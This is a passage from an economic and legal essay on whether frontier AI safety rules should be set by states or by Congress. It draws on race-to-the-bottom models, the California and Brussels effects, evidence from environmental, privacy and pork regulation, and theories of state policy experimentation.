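The game also leaves out taxes and subsidies. Suppose the strict rule costs the developer only 1. A state could keep the rule and attract the developer with a tax break worth slightly more than 1, losing less than if it gave up protection worth 4. The states might then bid against each other with tax breaks, and the developer would keep much of the value it creates, but both states would keep their rules. A state would drop the rule only if it cost the developer more than it was worth to residents. Partly for this reason, Wilson concluded from his review of the environmental models that whether a race can occur depends critically on which taxes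 and subsidies states can use. In practice, a governor may still prefer to weaken a rule because, unlike a tax break, a weaker rule does not appear in the state budget.

### Revesz and his critics

Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, attacked the race-to-the-bottom argument in a 1992 article and restated his case in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997). He compared states to sellers whose product is the right to locate in the state and whose price is taxes and regulation. He asked why competition among states is bad if competition among sellers of widgets is good, and he thought that those who believe in a race to the bottom should have to explain the difference. Revesz cited Oates and Schwab to show that competition can lead to the right environmental standards.

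He also pointed out that mobility guards against the opposite mistake, rules that are too strict. A state can impose such rules and let shareholders in other states pay for them, a form of cost exporting, only if the company can't leave. So critics of SB 1047 who warned that developers would leave California were also describing a reason for California to be careful.

Revesz argues that when Congress sets a national rule on one subject, states can shift their competition to another. Suppose one state has weak pollution rules and strong worker safety rules, a second state has the reverse, and companies are content to stay where they are. Congress then requires strong pollution rules everywhere. Costs rise in the first state but not in the second, so companies start to leave the first state, which weakens its worker safety rules to keep them. If Congress takes over worker safety too, states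 can compete on consumer protection, then on liability law, and finally on taxes. To end this competition, Congress would have to take over nearly everything that states do. Wilson similarly worried that governments that agree to coordinate one policy may compete harder on another.

States would probably keep competing, as Revesz says, but some kinds of competition do less damage than others. If Congress set a safety floor for frontier AI, states might offer developers larger tax breaks. A tax break mostly costs the state that gives it, while a weak safety rule can also endanger people elsewhere. Replacing weak rules with tax breaks would be an improvement, even if states competed as hard as before. Revesz allowed that a federal rule is desirable if its benefits exceed the harm it shifts to other programs.

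Several law professors replied to him. In *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, Engel (1997) surveyed state environmental regulators and reviewed studies of where firms locate. She concluded that many states relax their standards to attract industry but gain little from it, because the standards matter little to firms. Oates reports that 88 percent of the officials in her survey said concern about industry relocation affected environmental decisions in their state. This is good evidence that officials worry about losing firms, but weaker evidence that their standards are too lax, because states in Oates and Schwab's model also consider how a rule will affect investment and still set the right standards.

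Daniel Esty objected that states act strategically, unlike small firms in a competitive market, and that they commonly tax capital at a profit. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, answered that strategic behavior can also make rules too strict. For example, Esty had suggested that the state that wins a bidding war may have offered too much. If it offered tax breaks, it might lose money on the firm, and in the model its rules would then be too strict. Revesz called the evidence mixed on whether states tax or subsidize capital overall. He added that if states do regulate too strictly, the remedy is a federal ceiling, while Esty and Engel were defending federal floors.

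Revesz was right that theory alone doesn't tell us which way states will err, but one error may still be more likely than the other. He favored state regulation by default partly because people in different places want different amounts of environmental protection, and its benefits and costs vary by region. Those differences are much smaller for a pandemic or a national cyberattack. Even for environmental rules, he accepted that uniform national standards can make sense for products such as cars, because different state rules would break up the national market and sacrifice economies of scale. A frontier model resembles a car in this respect, for the reason Frazier gave when he contrasted AI with pork.

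### Evidence from environmental regulation

If states race to the bottom, we would expect them to have done little about pollution before Congress required it. Oates reviews the history of air pollution before the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 and finds a mixed record. Emissions of soot and other particles had fallen since the late 1940s. By 1956 there were about 82 local air pollution programs, and cities such as Pittsburgh and St. Louis had become much cleaner. Sulfur dioxide was also declining before 1970. But emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide kept growing until 1970 and fell significantly only afterwards.

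So states and cities did not all sacrifice clean air for business. But they did better on some pollutants than on others, and it may have helped that residents could see and smell smoke. Carbon monoxide is invisible, and people also can't see the risk that an AI model will help someone build a weapon until it has happened.

States have also set stricter rules than the federal minimums, which a state desperate for business would not do. They rarely did so for the main air pollutants, but Oates thinks that is because the federal standards were already extremely strict. Many states set tougher rules where federal law weighs costs against benefits, as it does for pesticides, and many also had tougher rules on hazardous waste. But by 1995 about half the states had passed laws barring their regulators from exceeding federal minimums in at least one environmental program, usually to attract or keep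 business.

The 1980s offered a more direct test. The Reagan administration moved some environmental responsibilities back to the states and cut federal environmental budgets. If only federal pressure had been preventing a race, states should have started to relax. Oates describes three studies of what they did:

- John List and Shelby Gerking used state data on environmental quality and on spending to reduce pollution. They separated lasting differences between states from changes that affected all states in a given year. In the Reagan years, most of these nationwide changes were either statistically insignificant or consistent with better environmental quality.
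- Daniel Millimet estimated a model on the years before Reagan took office and used it to predict what industry would spend on pollution control under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Actual spending was significantly higher than the prediction.
- Per Fredriksson and Millimet looked at whether states responded to one another between 1977 and 1994. Spending on pollution control in one state rose when neighboring states were stricter, but lax neighbors had no apparent effect.

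Oates concluded that the evidence gave little support to the idea of a race to the bottom and might even suggest the opposite. He repeated that conclusion in a later article for Resources, an environmental policy magazine.

Fredriksson and Millimet's study is the most informative of the three because it looks for the behavior that would drive a race. The other two compare whole periods, and spending and pollution can change for many reasons besides competition, including new technology. The federal standards of 1970 remained in force throughout, so none of the three studies shows what states would have done without a federal floor, which is the situation for frontier AI today.

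Early studies found that strict rules did little to drive firms away. Virginia McConnell and Schwab, for example, found that regional differences in environmental rules had no apparent influence on where car companies put assembly plants. Later work with better data found larger effects. Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson found that new plants in polluting industries appeared at a rate 26 to 45 percent higher in places that met federal air standards than in places that didn't, where regulators were stricter.

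This later work weakens Engel's claim that states gain almost nothing by relaxing their rules. It also makes the results from the 1980s more striking, since states apparently had something to gain by relaxing their rules and still did not race to the bottom. The most likely explanation is that voters valued clean air more than the gains from lax rules, as with the developer worth 6. In an earlier article for Resources, Oates noted that the race-to-the-bottom argument, taken seriously, is an argument against state and local government in general, because it implies that competition will also ruin schools and every other public service.

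### A handful of very large developers

The environmental evidence comes mostly from industries with many firms and plants. Roughly five companies train frontier models, so several of Oates and Schwab's conditions do not hold.

In their model, investment arrives in small amounts, and a state that makes no profit from taxing capital is indifferent to slightly more or less of it. But a developer's headquarters is a large investment that goes to one state. That state may gain a great deal, especially if highly paid employees pay state income tax, and a rival state gains nothing. The few states with a realistic chance of attracting a headquarters will also watch one another closely, which the model rules out.

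Frontier AI doesn't fit the condition about costs either. Training a model takes an enormous investment, but the company can then sell it to millions of people, so large developers have a big cost advantage. For such industries, Revesz cites James Markusen, Edward Morey and Nancy Olewiler, who found that competition between states can make pollution rules either too lax or too strict, depending on firm, plant and transportation costs. Revesz also says that a firm with market power can extract a rule that is too lax, while a state with market power can impose one that is too strict. OpenAI and California each have some market power, so the theory gives no clear prediction.

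Bidding for one large firm is not always wasteful. Wilson describes a model by Dan Black and William Hoyt in which bidding sometimes leads a firm to a better location and never to a worse one. In another, by Gary Biglaiser and Claudio Mezzetti, governors want to impress voters before an election, and the firm may end up in the wrong place. The second model seems to fit AI companies better, because a governor can impress voters by announcing that a famous one is coming to the state.

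Having few developers also limits how many states will race. Suppose fifty states compete for the developer worth 10, which divides itself evenly among the states with the laxest rules. If all fifty are strict, each gets 4.2. The first state to become lax gets the whole 10, and a second gains by joining it because each then gets 5. If a third joined, each lax state would get only 3.3, less than the 4 it would get by keeping its rule, so only two become lax. The fifty states together then get 202 instead of 210, a loss of about 4 percent. Even the developer worth 6, which caused no race between two states, could now find one lax host. Adding states therefore helps a developer find a lax one but makes competition less likely to weaken the rules everywhere.

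This outcome is tolerable if the harm is local, because 48 states still protect their residents, but if the harm crosses state lines, one lax state may be enough to endanger everyone. Suppose the rule protects the whole country, but only while the developer's host state enforces it. If the first state goes lax, it gains 5.8 and the other 49 lose at least 196 in total. For frontier AI, developers' ability to move is therefore most dangerous when harm crosses state lines, and a federal floor on catastrophic risks is much easier to justify than federal control of every AI rule.

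In all of these models, a company escapes a state's rule by leaving the state. A factory can do that, but an AI developer can't escape by moving if the rule binds every developer that does business in the state, as Wiener said SB 1047 would.

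## The case for California leading through its market size

A developer that dislikes a state's rule on sales to its residents can follow it nationwide, make a separate version of its product for that state, or stop selling there. If following the rule nationwide is cheapest, people in all fifty states get the strict version, and one large state has in effect set a national rule.

### Two ways for a strict rule to spread

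The political scientist David Vogel named this kind of race to the top the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to an essay collection that grew out of the book, reports that nearly all scholars who have studied the question dispute the popular belief that global competition causes a race to the bottom. Vogel went further, arguing that competition can make rules stricter.

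Vogel's best-known example was California's limits on car exhaust. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu wrote that General Motors builds all its cars to California's standard because one design costs less than two. Vogel's own explanation was political. He argued that carmakers already meeting a strict standard in one place had a reason to lobby for it elsewhere, where it would also bind their local rivals. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) points out that Vogel never suggested that California's rules changed the cars sold in states without similar rules.

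Legal scholars call the spread of a rule "de facto" when companies apply it everywhere and "de jure" when other governments copy it. Ohio's legislature votes on any California law it copies and can later amend or repeal it, but it plays no part when developers follow California's law in Ohio on their own. De facto spread can lead to copying, because adopting a rule that companies already follow has very little downside for a second state.

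Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applied the idea to the European Union. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU exports its rules to the rest of the world without treaties or other governments' cooperation. She set out five conditions for a market to have this power:

- **Market size.** Companies must lose more by leaving than by complying. California has about 12 percent of the U.S. population, but a smaller share of a developer's worldwide sales.
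- **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs the expertise to write a workable rule and the power to punish companies that break it. In a review of a later book by Vogel, Evans (2018) stresses that California built strong agencies and paid for research. California also has an advantage over foreign regulators, since the Constitution generally requires other states to honor its court judgments.
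- **Strict standards.** If California's rule is no stricter than anyone else's, there is nothing to spread.
- **Inelastic targets.** The people or things that the rule covers must stay put. Few Californians would move to Nevada for a different chatbot, but investors readily move their money.
- **Nondivisibility.** It must be costly to follow the rule in one place and ignore it in another.

Rules for sales to Californians meet the condition about inelastic targets, because a company can't avoid them by moving its offices. California can therefore lead a race to the top on these rules even if it fears a race to the bottom on rules for companies with offices in the state.

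### A developer's three options

Suppose a developer earns a yearly profit of P from its California customers. Complying with a new California rule has a fixed cost of F, such as the salaries of a testing team. It also costs c on sales in California, and would cost o on sales everywhere else if the developer applied the rule there too. Both c and o include profits lost because the product is slower, dearer or less useful. Keeping a second version of the product costs D. The developer then compares three costs:

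- Comply everywhere: F + c + o
- Keep a separate California version: F + c + D
- Leave California: P

Complying everywhere is cheapest when extending the rule to other customers costs less than keeping two versions (o < D) and the total cost of compliance is less than the profit from California (F + c + o < P).

Now suppose all the customers are American. The developer earns $1,200 million a year in California and $8,800 million in the other states, and a second training run would cost $1,100 million a year. California considers three rules. The first requires testing, which has a fixed cost of $100 million and reduces profits by 1 percent wherever the rule applies. The second requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. It costs the same to obey, but the developer can switch the notice on by location for $20 million. The third requires the developer to remove a popular capability during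 training. It has the same fixed cost but reduces profits by 15 percent.

| California's rule | Comply everywhere | Separate California version | Leave California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | $200 million | $1,212 million | $1,200 million |
| Identify chatbots as AI | $200 million | $132 million | $1,200 million |
| Remove a popular capability | $1,600 million | $1,380 million | $1,200 million |

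The developer tests its models for everyone, shows the notice only to Californians, and leaves the state rather than remove the capability. California therefore leads only on rules that are fairly cheap to follow and hard to apply in California alone.

The testing rule is so cheap in this example that states much smaller than California could impose it on the whole country. A state would need to provide more than $200 million of the developer's profit, or 2 percent of the total, and more than a dozen states have over 2 percent of the population. If half the profit came from abroad, a state would need more than 4 percent of the American market. Only California, Texas, Florida and New York have that share of the population.

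If several states are big enough to lead, developers will follow the strictest of them, which may not be California. Frankenreiter notes that laws can also be strict in different ways. If California required a public safety plan and New York required an outside audit, a developer selling the same product nationwide would do both, and the country would be subject to a combination of rules that no legislature had chosen.

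### Which AI rules can be split by state

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a similar choice for companies facing the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal. They ask how early in production a company would have to "fork" its system into two versions. A company decides what to build, gathers data, trains the model, adjusts it for particular uses, tests it and adds an interface. If a rule concerns the training data, the company may have to collect new data and train a second model, but it can meet a rule about what users see by changing the interface for some of them and keeping the same model.

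Tesla did something similar in Europe. After the rules on driver assistance changed there in 2018, it used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Training rules are hard to apply state by state because one training run serves every user. Frazier raised this as an objection to state rules, but it is also why a state might be able to lead. The same is true of testing. Once a developer has tested a model for California, it has the results for users everywhere and would save nothing by ignoring them in other states. Security against theft also protects everyone, because a thief who copies the model in one place can use it anywhere.

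Notices and age checks are easy to limit to one state, since a website can usually detect roughly where a visitor is. Many rules about what a model may say are also fairly easy to limit this way, because a developer can train one model and then add a filter, or some inexpensive further training, for users in that state.

Some laws combine both kinds of rule. SB 1047 would have required developers to test a model and then withhold it if an unreasonable risk remained. The tests would have benefited the whole country, but a law that only banned selling a dangerous model to Californians would not, because the developer could still sell it in Texas.

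### What has happened since 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the AI Act to spread beyond Europe, both because companies would follow them elsewhere and because other governments would copy them. They thought companies would probably apply some requirements for general-purpose models worldwide, especially if compliance meant changing how they trained the models. They saw only a modest chance that companies would extend notices about AI to users outside Europe. They also mentioned that California's AI rules might influence federal ones.

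The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, although Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that many countries were moving away from strict AI regulation. The EU also issued a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply, and the trade publication TechInformed reported that most of the largest developers signed it despite misgivings.

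Complying with the code everywhere may cost developers very little. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared the code's safety and security measures with what companies had already published. It found precedents for most of the measures in the documents of at least five companies. If the cost is that low, o is close to zero in the notation above, and the rule should spread easily. But a rule that spreads because companies already follow it changes little about what they do, though it may make it harder for them to stop.

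Some broader evidence suggests that the Act has influence abroad. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cited the Act in their disclosures, 47 percent had headquarters outside the EU. The analysis described the effect as visible and significant but "not yet broad-based". The 47 percent figure is weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because a foreign company that sells in Europe has to obey the Act there and may cite it without changing anything elsewhere. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies have responded to European technology rules by changing only their European services or making special versions for Europe. The theory predicts this response when companies can easily comply in one market without changing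 what they do in others.

SB 53 consists mainly of duties that are hard to split, but whether it caused any change outside California is a separate question.

### Evidence from privacy law

People most often claim to see this effect in privacy. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, although the law did not cover American companies' dealings with American users. Frankenreiter tested whether other companies did the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites about once a week from late 2017 to late 2019, and had 150 American sites' policies checked by hand against nine of the GDPR's requirements, such as the right to have personal data erased.

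By October 2018, 52 of the 150 sites met most of the requirements for European users, but only 10 met most of them for Americans. On average, the sites met 2.98 of the nine requirements for Europeans and 1.23 for Americans. Some companies that had treated everyone alike later stopped doing so. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their data, but by January 2019 the company offered this only "in certain jurisdictions".

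Frankenreiter also tested whether some companies treated everyone alike because of the cost of keeping two versions. If so, small sites and sites with mostly European users should have been the most likely to treat everyone alike, because they had the least to lose by extending the rules to everyone else. But among the 70 sites that strengthened their policies, the share of European users made no detectable difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. Dating and adult sites were also especially likely to do this, probably because their customers care a lot about privacy. Frankenreiter suggests the largest companies may have wanted to reassure customers or to persuade American regulators that new laws were unnecessary.

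Siegmann and Anderljung saw the GDPR's reach as greater. They cite a Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, which found that 58 percent of popular websites gave American users the rights both to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. The two results are closer than they look, because Colvin's figure covers two rights while Frankenreiter's covers nine requirements. A company can also offer Americans only the rights that cost it least to provide and keep the rest for Europeans.

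Frankenreiter's study is good evidence that a strict rule won't spread just because a big market adopts it. It is weaker evidence about rules on training or testing, because a company can easily limit a legal right to people in one place, while changes to a website's basic design, he acknowledges, may be harder to limit. He cites another study, by Christian Peukert and colleagues, which found that websites around the world relied less on outside services after the GDPR took effect. The largest online companies also applied the law everywhere most often, and some of them develop frontier AI. But if they applied it everywhere to please customers or regulators, they can change their minds, as Airbnb did.

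For privacy, states copying one another may have mattered more than costs did. The legal scholar Bilyana Petkova argued that leading states start races to the top in privacy law, and that some large companies build those states' standards into their business. *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2019) reports that in the year after the GDPR took effect, more than half the states proposed broad privacy bills or set up task forces to consider them. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Europe, how much to the privacy law California passed in 2018, and how much to a concern the states shared.

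### Evidence from pork and cars

California's Proposition 12, the pork law that Frazier contrasted with AI rules, sets standards for how pigs are housed, even on farms outside the state. If farmers and packers had switched all their production to California's standard, pork prices would have risen roughly as much elsewhere as in California. If they had met the standard only for pork sold in California, prices would have risen mainly there.

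Pork producers split the market. *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares grocery prices in California with those in the rest of the country, excluding Massachusetts, which has a similar law. In the two years after full enforcement began in January 2024, the price gap was 72.7 cents a pound wider than before. Pork loin went from 2 percent cheaper in California to 29.8 percent more expensive. Sausage, which the law exempts, was 8.6 percent more expensive both before and after. Only 5.3 percent of the pork in wholesale reports met the new standard, and California's share of the country's pork purchases fell from 8.5 to 7.1 percent.

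Early results showed a larger price rise for loin, 41 percent, and economists expected the effect to shrink as the industry adjusted, according to the University of California's agriculture division, UC ANR. It did shrink for loin, but two years later the overall price gap showed no sign of closing. Most of the extra cost to shoppers was added between the packing plant and the store. The retail gap in California and Massachusetts widened almost three times as much as the wholesale premium for compliant pork. Handling two kinds of pork may be expensive, though stores may also have raised their margins.

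For pork, D was smaller than o, meaning that keeping two supply chains cost less than changing how farmers raise nearly all the country's pigs. Californians voted for the rule and have paid for much of it, which is how Oates would have wanted a local rule to work. Because separate supply chains cost less, California's market size gave the state little influence over pork that people eat elsewhere.

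Cars remain the best example of California's influence, but even there the evidence supports copying more clearly than it supports Goldsmith and Wu's account. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found that developing countries that exported cars and parts to countries with stricter emission standards tended to have stricter standards at home. The effect doesn't seem to extend to pollution in general. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) used state data from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on what other states' industries spent to reduce pollution.

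### Is the strictest rule a good one?

A rule can meet all of Bradford's conditions and still be bad. Regulatory capacity helps, but capable officials in a large market can still make a mistake, and companies will follow the mistaken rule everywhere if they can't easily limit compliance to that market and complying is cheap enough. People outside California would then live with a rule they had no vote on. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), the lawyer Oliver Roberts warned that California's AI rules "could effectively dictate AI policy for the rest of the country". ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) makes the same complaint about the EU, objecting that its rules spread to countries whose people had no say in them and whose circumstances are different.

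Frankenreiter adds a statistical reason for concern. Suppose the right level of strictness is 50, and five large states aiming for it choose 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. Their average is exactly right, but developers that sell the same product nationwide have to satisfy the strictest state, so the whole country gets 60. The error is likely to grow with the number of states.

That argument assumes that states are as likely to regulate too little as too much. In the earlier example of spillovers, every state regulated too little, so the strictest state was the closest to being right, and it would do no harm for everyone to follow it. But if California exports most of a rule's costs, it may regulate too much, and the spread of its rule makes that mistake more expensive.

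Bradford responds to the complaint about democracy by arguing that a country's own rules may not reflect what its people want. She says businesses have more influence than consumers over American law, so a strict foreign rule may bring Americans closer to the protection they would choose. Frankenreiter agrees that this can happen, but thinks it depends on how badly the political process has failed in each place. The argument is risky to rely on, because almost anyone who dislikes a law can claim that the process behind it was flawed.

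People in Ohio had no vote on California's rule, but they also have no vote when a developer in San Francisco decides how carefully to test a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Ohioans are represented in Congress, which can replace California's rule with a national one. But Congress is slow and has not passed a frontier AI law, so a bad California rule could last for years.

The reply is strongest for catastrophic risks, which cross state lines and which people everywhere want to avoid. It is much weaker when the harm is local and people reasonably disagree about it. A rule requiring developers to train models on data that meets California's definition of fairness would be just as hard to apply in only one state as a rule on testing for biological weapons, and it would impose California's answer to a contested question on the other 49 states.

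A bad rule is also harder to recognize when it spreads nationwide. Because pork producers split their market, economists could compare prices in California with prices elsewhere and work out what Proposition 12 cost. If every developer follows California's testing rule for every model, economists will have no state without the rule to use as a comparison.

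## The case for letting several states experiment

When nobody knows which rule works best, other states can learn from a state that tries one. A result from a small state can be as useful as one from California, so this case for state rules does not depend on market power. Economists call this argument laboratory federalism, after a 1932 dissent in which Justice Louis Brandeis compared a state to a laboratory that could test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country."

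Oates's theorem favors local choice because people in different places want different things. The case for experimenting holds even if they all want the same thing, as long as they don't know how to get it. That describes frontier AI fairly well. Lawmakers could make developers publish safety plans, pay for outside audits or accept liability for harm, but nobody has much experience with any of these. Lofgren complained that SB 1047 relied on tests that did not yet exist, but a national law passed at the same time would have had the same problem, and no state would have been trying anything else.

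### What a trial is worth

Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, offer a simple way to value a trial. Let q be the chance that a new rule works. In the first period, the rule brings the state S if it works and costs F if it fails, compared with current law. In the second period, which counts δ times as much as the first, the state keeps a rule that worked and drops one that failed. A state that runs the only trial therefore expects

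qS − (1 − q)F + δqS

A state that waits and copies the rule if it works expects δqγS, where γ measures how well a rule that works in one state works in another.

Suppose a state tries a rule that is equally likely to succeed or fail. A success gains the state 10 per period, and a failure loses it 18 in the first period, after which it drops the rule. In a second period, which counts equally, the other 49 states can copy a successful rule, but it works only 80 percent as well for them. The state that runs the trial has an expected gain of 1, while each of the others has an expected gain of 4 from waiting. The country's expected gain is 197, of which 196 goes to the states that waited.

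Suppose a second state considers trying a different rule with the same odds. It would get 3 by trying the rule and 4 by waiting, so it waits. But a second trial would add 97 to the national total, because it raises the chance that at least one of the rules works. The states run only one trial, although seven would be best for the country.

### Why states may run too few trials

*Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) was the first paper to model this problem. Cai and Treisman credit her with showing that local governments acting separately can both free-ride on each other's trials and waste effort on duplicates. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) found that free riding gets worse as the number of states grows and as states become more alike, since a similar state's results are a better guide.

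States copy each other, sometimes without learning much. Strumpf recounts that ten states copied a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors. But in surveys he cites, state legislators and administrators say they look at what other states have done before proposing policies.

Three states have frontier AI laws, which is more than the example predicts. One explanation is that states get outside help. The law professors Tyler and Gerken argue that networks of interest groups, activists and funders are the real laboratories of democracy, because they perform most of the tasks needed to enact a new policy. This help makes it easier for a state to go first, but it may also reduce variety, since a group with one model bill will probably take it to every state.

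Economists disagree about how varied the states' experiments would be. In Cai and Treisman's model, states that don't coordinate may all try the most promising rule and neglect others with a reasonable chance of success. In Strumpf's model, a state learns more by trying something its neighbor hasn't, so local control can lead to more experiments when there are several possible rules. *Laboratories of Democracy*, a model of politicians who care about their careers, also predicts that local politicians will choose more varied policies than national ones. In that model, though, the country learns more from local control only if the districts are similar enough. States are probably similar enough in the case of catastrophic AI risks, but similarity also makes it more tempting for each state to wait for others to experiment.

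A national government can run experiments too. Cai and Treisman describe a 2003 survey that counted well over 100 local pilot schemes in Britain in five years, on subjects from smoking to help for single parents. They conclude that national governments usually run at least as many experiments as local ones, and often more than they should, because a national politician can lose the districts where the experiments took place and still win the election. Strumpf assumes instead that a national government must treat everyone alike, and notes that in practice it nearly always does.

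A national agency could not easily pilot frontier AI rules by district, since one training run serves every user. It could instead vary its rules by developer, requiring outside audits of some and public reports from others. The comparison would be crude with roughly five developers, and those under the stricter rule would object. But because a national agency can also experiment, the case for state experiments has to depend on the plausible political claim that Congress won't set up such pilots.

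### How a later federal rule changes what states try

States may also try the wrong rules. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad 2013), two states want somewhat different rules. Each picks a rule and decides whether to fund a trial of it. After seeing both results, each state keeps its own rule or switches to its neighbor's. A state that switches gives something up, because its neighbor designed the rule for different preferences. Both states would do best to try rules near the middle, so that if one state's trial failed, the other's rule would be closer to what it wants.

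In the model, states often try rules that are too far apart. Each tries a rule its neighbor will dislike, so that the neighbor can't just wait and copy it. Suppose a trial costs 0.3 and succeeds half the time, a success is worth 1, and a state loses 0.2 times the squared distance between the rule it ends up with and the one it likes best. If the states' favorite rules are 0.9 apart, they try rules about 1.1 apart, when the best distance would be 0.45. States that are more alike try rules even further apart, until they are so alike that only one of them runs a trial.

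In Callander and Harstad's model, two states each try a rule, expecting the national government to wait for both results and then impose one of the rules on everyone. Each state wants its own rule to win, so it has a reason to try something the median national voter would accept. Callander and Harstad compare this to a tournament. This part of the model is more useful than its suggestion that a legislature would write a bad rule to discourage its neighbors from copying it, which is hard to believe.

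The tournament does not always produce more trials. A state has more reason to run its own trial when a neighbor's will probably fail, because otherwise it may have to live with the neighbor's failed rule. It has less reason when the neighbor's trial will probably succeed, because the national government may then discard the state's own rule even if it works. Once the results are in, forcing one rule on every state is also wasteful, since each would have chosen better for itself. Callander and Harstad accept that waste in exchange for better trials. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) quotes Callander as saying that such federal guidance is "not a power grab" and is integral to getting the most out of state laboratories.

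The tournament therefore works if Congress waits until the states have tried their rules and then adopts one. A moratorium on state AI laws, like the one Stout defended, would stop the trials before they produced results. A federal law that set state rules aside without replacing them would give states no prize to compete for, because Congress would adopt none of their rules.

### A legislature with interests of its own

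The argument so far has assumed that the national government serves the whole country, even if clumsily. *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods* (Besley and Coate, 2003) drops that assumption, along with Oates's assumption that a national government must provide the same amount everywhere.

In their model, two districts each have a public service that also benefits the other. A typical resident of district i values the amounts gᵢ (at home) and gⱼ (next door) at

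mᵢ × [(1 − k) ln gᵢ + k ln gⱼ]

Here mᵢ is how much district i values the service, and k measures the spillover. At k = 0 residents care only about their own district's service, and at k = ½ they care equally about both. If each unit costs 1, the best amount for district i, including the benefit to its neighbor, is mᵢ(1 − k) + mⱼk. A district that decides for itself ignores that benefit and provides only mᵢ(1 − k). A national planner who must treat both districts alike provides the average of m₁ and m₂. That amount allows for the spillover but suits neither district exactly, which is the trade-off Oates described between spillovers and tailoring.

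Then Besley and Coate replace the planner with a legislature. Each district elects one representative, taxpayers everywhere share the cost equally, and each representative is equally likely to be in control. The one in control provides 2mᵢ(1 − k) at home and 2mᵢk in the other district. The factor of 2 appears because the other district pays half the bill. With no spillovers (k = 0), the winner's district gets twice the right amount and the loser's gets nothing.

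Larger spillovers soften the conflict, because the winner then cares about the service next door. Simpson (2020), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives the formulas for total welfare. They imply these values of k above which national provision does better than local choice:

| Districts' tastes | Planner who treats both alike | Legislature that one district controls |
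|---|---|---|
| Identical | Any k above 0 | 0.32 |
| One values the service 50 percent more | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Politics makes the biggest difference when the districts are identical. In that case, a planner would do better than local choice if there were any spillover, but the legislature does better only once residents value their neighbor's service nearly half as much as their own.

A more cooperative legislature doesn't solve the problem. If representatives maximize their joint benefit, voters have a reason to elect someone whose tastes are more extreme than their own. When districts are identical and there are no spillovers, each elects a representative who values the service twice as much as its typical voter does, and the country spends twice what it should. When spillovers are full and tastes differ, the district that wants less elects someone who wants none, the other elects someone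 who wants twice as much as it does, and the country provides exactly the amount the second district wants.

National provision can therefore go wrong even when spillovers are as large as possible, but it still does much better than local choice. If one district values the service at 1.5 and the other at 1, the ideal at full spillover is 1.25 in each. A legislature that one district controls provides either 1.5 or 1 in both, while the districts acting alone provide 0.75 and 0.5. The legislature achieves about 90 percent of the possible improvement over local choice. Besley and Coate's model supports national rules for a pandemic risk that threatens every state equally.

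Cai and Treisman suggest that models of this kind are biased toward local government because they compare a flawed national legislature with local governments without those flaws. State legislatures also have districts and coalitions. A model by Eckhard Janeba and John Wilson, which Agrawal and colleagues describe, is more balanced. In it, some jurisdictions capture national decisions and favor themselves, while local governments distort their own choices to attract capital. The best division of tasks depends on which problem is worse.

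The part of the model about shared taxes doesn't fit AI safety rules well, since developers bear most of the cost and there is little public money to divide. The part about control fits better, because the national rule depends on who is in power and everyone has to live with it. Rubenstein notes in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) that President Trump immediately rescinded President Biden's sweeping executive order on AI and replaced it with a deregulatory agenda. That swing came from a change of president rather than a change of coalition in Congress, but a developer or a worried citizen would have felt it the same way.

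### The rule Congress is likely to pass

In Besley and Coate's model, the legislature always provides something. But Congress may do nothing, which is the failure that matters most for frontier AI. We should compare state rules with the national rule Congress is likely to pass, and account for the chance that it passes none.

In the earlier example of spillovers, one state acting alone chose 50 units of safety, for a net national benefit of 3,450, while the ideal national rule of 94 units was worth 4,418. If Congress set a ceiling of 30 units, the benefit would fall to 2,370, almost a third less than under the state's rule. If federal law blocked state rules while Congress deliberated, Congress would need at least a 78 percent chance of passing the ideal rule for the wait to be worthwhile. These figures assume that the state pays for its own rule. If it doesn't, they make state rules look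 better than they are.

Rubenstein makes a similar argument without the arithmetic. He accepts that a single national policy is attractive, but says it would require a shared view of what AI policy should "optimize for", and that the country is far from having one. Until then, federalism gives people who disagree somewhere to try their ideas, though he does not assume that states will get the rules right. He expects the best results when state and federal governments sometimes cooperate and sometimes work against each other, and he thinks too little friction can be as dangerous as too much.

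The argument for letting states set different rules is persuasive for AI in hiring, schools and policing, where Americans want different things. It is weaker for catastrophic risks. Nobody wants an engineered pandemic, and although people disagree about how much innovation to give up to prevent one, the harm would still cross state lines. For those risks, state experiments are mainly valuable because we don't know what works and Congress hasn't acted.

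The same realism should apply to the states. They may copy each other's mistakes, wait for another state to go first, or pass laws and never check the results. State laws serve as experiments only if someone measures their effects.

### Do leaking costs ruin the experiment?

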